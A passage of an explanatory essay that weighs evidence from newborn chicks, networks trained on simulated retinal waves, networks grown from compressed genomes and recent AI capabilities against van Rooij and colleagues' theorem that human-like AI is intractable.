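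Other experiments make the match look less close. The transformers had no control over what they saw. In *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023), the machines moved around the virtual chamber themselves. They learned to stay near the object, as chicks do, but mostly recognized it only from familiar angles. Chicks also seem to start with more than their visual experience gives them. In one experiment in *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), eight chicks grew up with virtual objects that jumped to another place while out of sight, but still behaved as if hidden objects stay where they are. A learner that merely fitted its experience should have expected the jumps.

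Some of what chicks start with may come from learning before they hatch. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) trained similar networks on up to 160,000 images of simulated retinal waves. Afterwards, the early layers responded to edges, while the later layers drew on larger areas of the image and grouped objects by shape instead of colour. All three features occur in the visual systems of newborn animals. None of them appeared when the researchers shuffled the images so that the waves no longer moved smoothly.

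Their inference that there is no need to assume a central role for genes in organizing the visual system goes too far. The networks show that learning from waves could produce such an organization, but animals may get it in another way. Barabási and colleagues' silenced zebrafish show that at least some visual circuits grow without any activity to learn from. Learning from waves also depends on genes, which have to produce a retina that makes the waves.

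Neither the chicks nor these networks learned anything from human behaviour. In a closer parallel to a child learning words, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues in 2024 trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head and on what people nearby were saying. Given a word and four pictures, the network chose the right picture about 62 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The network learned far less than the child did, but it also had only a small fraction of the child's experience.

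### Networks that grow

Engineers can also grow a network from a compressed "genome", as Shuvaev and colleagues did. Each artificial neuron has a short label, and the genome is a much smaller network that takes the labels of two neurons and computes the strength of the connection between them. Suppose 784 neurons each connect to 800 others, which makes 627,200 connections. If each label has 10 bits, the genome needs 20 inputs. With 30 units between its inputs and its output, it consists of 661 numbers, about one for every 950 connections it specifies. Shuvaev and colleagues found that a network grown from such a genome could, before any training of its own, perform almost as well as a fully trained one.

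That network appears all at once, but others develop in stages. In 2023 Elias Najarro, Shyam Sudhakaran and Sebastian Risi grew networks in which every neuron runs the same small program, which receives signals only from neighbouring neurons and determines when to add a new neuron. These networks handled only simple tasks. Pandey and colleagues also mention 2019 simulations in which Guruprasad Raghavan and Matt Thomson grew an orderly map of the retina from a single cell. The simulations used retinal waves and a rule that changes a connection's strength according to the timing of the signals on either side of it.

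Machines can grow, at least on a small scale, but someone had to find the rules of growth first. Raghavan and Thomson borrowed theirs from biology. Shuvaev and colleagues found theirs by training, adjusting the genome until the networks it specified did well. Najarro and colleagues also used training, including a process modelled on evolution. So when a network performs well from the start, its ability comes from an earlier search, much as a newborn animal's abilities come from natural selection.

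If engineers tuned a genome on samples of human behaviour, the tuning and growth together would be a method for AI-by-Learning, so the theorem would apply to the combined process. Keeping the genome small could even make the task harder, since Hirahara's instances are hard because the program has to be so short. Shuvaev and colleagues avoided that difficulty because they only needed a genome much shorter than a list of connections, not the shortest possible one.

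### A machine that learns as children do

In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) propose copying more of what children do. They complain that engineers do much of the learning for their machines. People collect and filter the data, choose the order of training and define success. Once a system is in use, it learns essentially nothing more. A toddler with a new toy, by contrast, switches on their own between trying things out, watching another child and listening to an adult.

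Their design has a part called System A, which learns by observation, for example by predicting one part of what it sees or hears from another. It can handle a great deal of data, but it has no means of deciding what to look at next, and it struggles to distinguish causes from correlations. System B learns by acting. It looks for a policy π, a way of choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total reward

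J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)],

where r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. System B can discover what its actions cause, but it often needs a huge number of attempts. A controller, System M, switches between the two and directs information to them.

System A can reduce the number of attempts System B needs by giving it a compact description of the world. Dupoux and colleagues cite a program that learned such a description from the pixels of Atari games and then played as well as a program given a hand-made description of each game's state. Newborns may benefit similarly from blurred vision and from muscles that work in groups, because both leave them with less to sort out at first.

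Dupoux and colleagues suggest setting the controller and the starting states of the other two systems by imitating evolution. In an inner loop, each machine learns over a simulated life, and an outer loop adjusts the starting point of later machines according to how well earlier ones did. This is slow, because each trial in the outer loop takes a whole simulated life. If one life took a day to simulate on one computer, 10,000 would take 27 years, although many computers could share the work.

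So far this is only a plan. But such a machine would choose its own experience and start from an evolved endowment, two of the features that might exempt children from the theorem.

### Have AI systems remained decoys?

Van Rooij and colleagues predicted in 2024 that any AI system built in the next few decades would be a decoy. In late 2026, the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the companies that develop them. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. In these fields, AI now matches human experts and sometimes surpasses them.

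The 2024 paper says that "human(-like or -level)" cognition is intractable to build, which sounds like a prediction that machines would not do as well as they now do in software and mathematics. One possible reply is that the paper defines the human level by generality, the ability to bring any belief to bear on any new problem, and that success in those two fields falls short of that. This reply is becoming harder to defend, because the same model can write a program, work on a proof and discuss a novel.

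The proof, however, concerns how closely a machine resembles humans, not how capable it is. Solving a problem that defeated generations of mathematicians does not make a machine more human-like, just as multiplying twenty-digit numbers does not make a calculator more human-like. Such a success therefore does not refute the prediction about likeness.

Conversation is a better test of how human-like a system is. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat for five minutes with both a human and a language model, then say which was which. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular persona, people took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Van Rooij and colleagues expect results like this, because they hold that AI systems look human in casual tests and fail rigorous ones, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like has not tested it critically enough.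 Centaur's trouble with digits and card sorting fits that pattern. But the prediction needs an independent standard of rigour, because no result could count against the prediction if every test that a machine passes is judged too easy.

The claim that AI systems will be wrong in exponentially many situations is weaker than it sounds. There are 2ⁿ possible situations described by n bits, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰ when n = 100. A system that was wrong in only one in a million would still be wrong in more than 10²⁴ of them. At any fixed error rate above zero, the number of errors grows exponentially with n. Two people would also differ in exponentially many situations.

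The theorem's measure is the share of situations, weighted by how often they occur, in which a machine behaves as people might. A decoy could do hardly any better than chance by this measure, but Centaur at the slot machines and a good language model in conversation both do better than that. Nobody can measure the share across all of human life, because real researchers, unlike Ingenia, cannot draw random samples from it.
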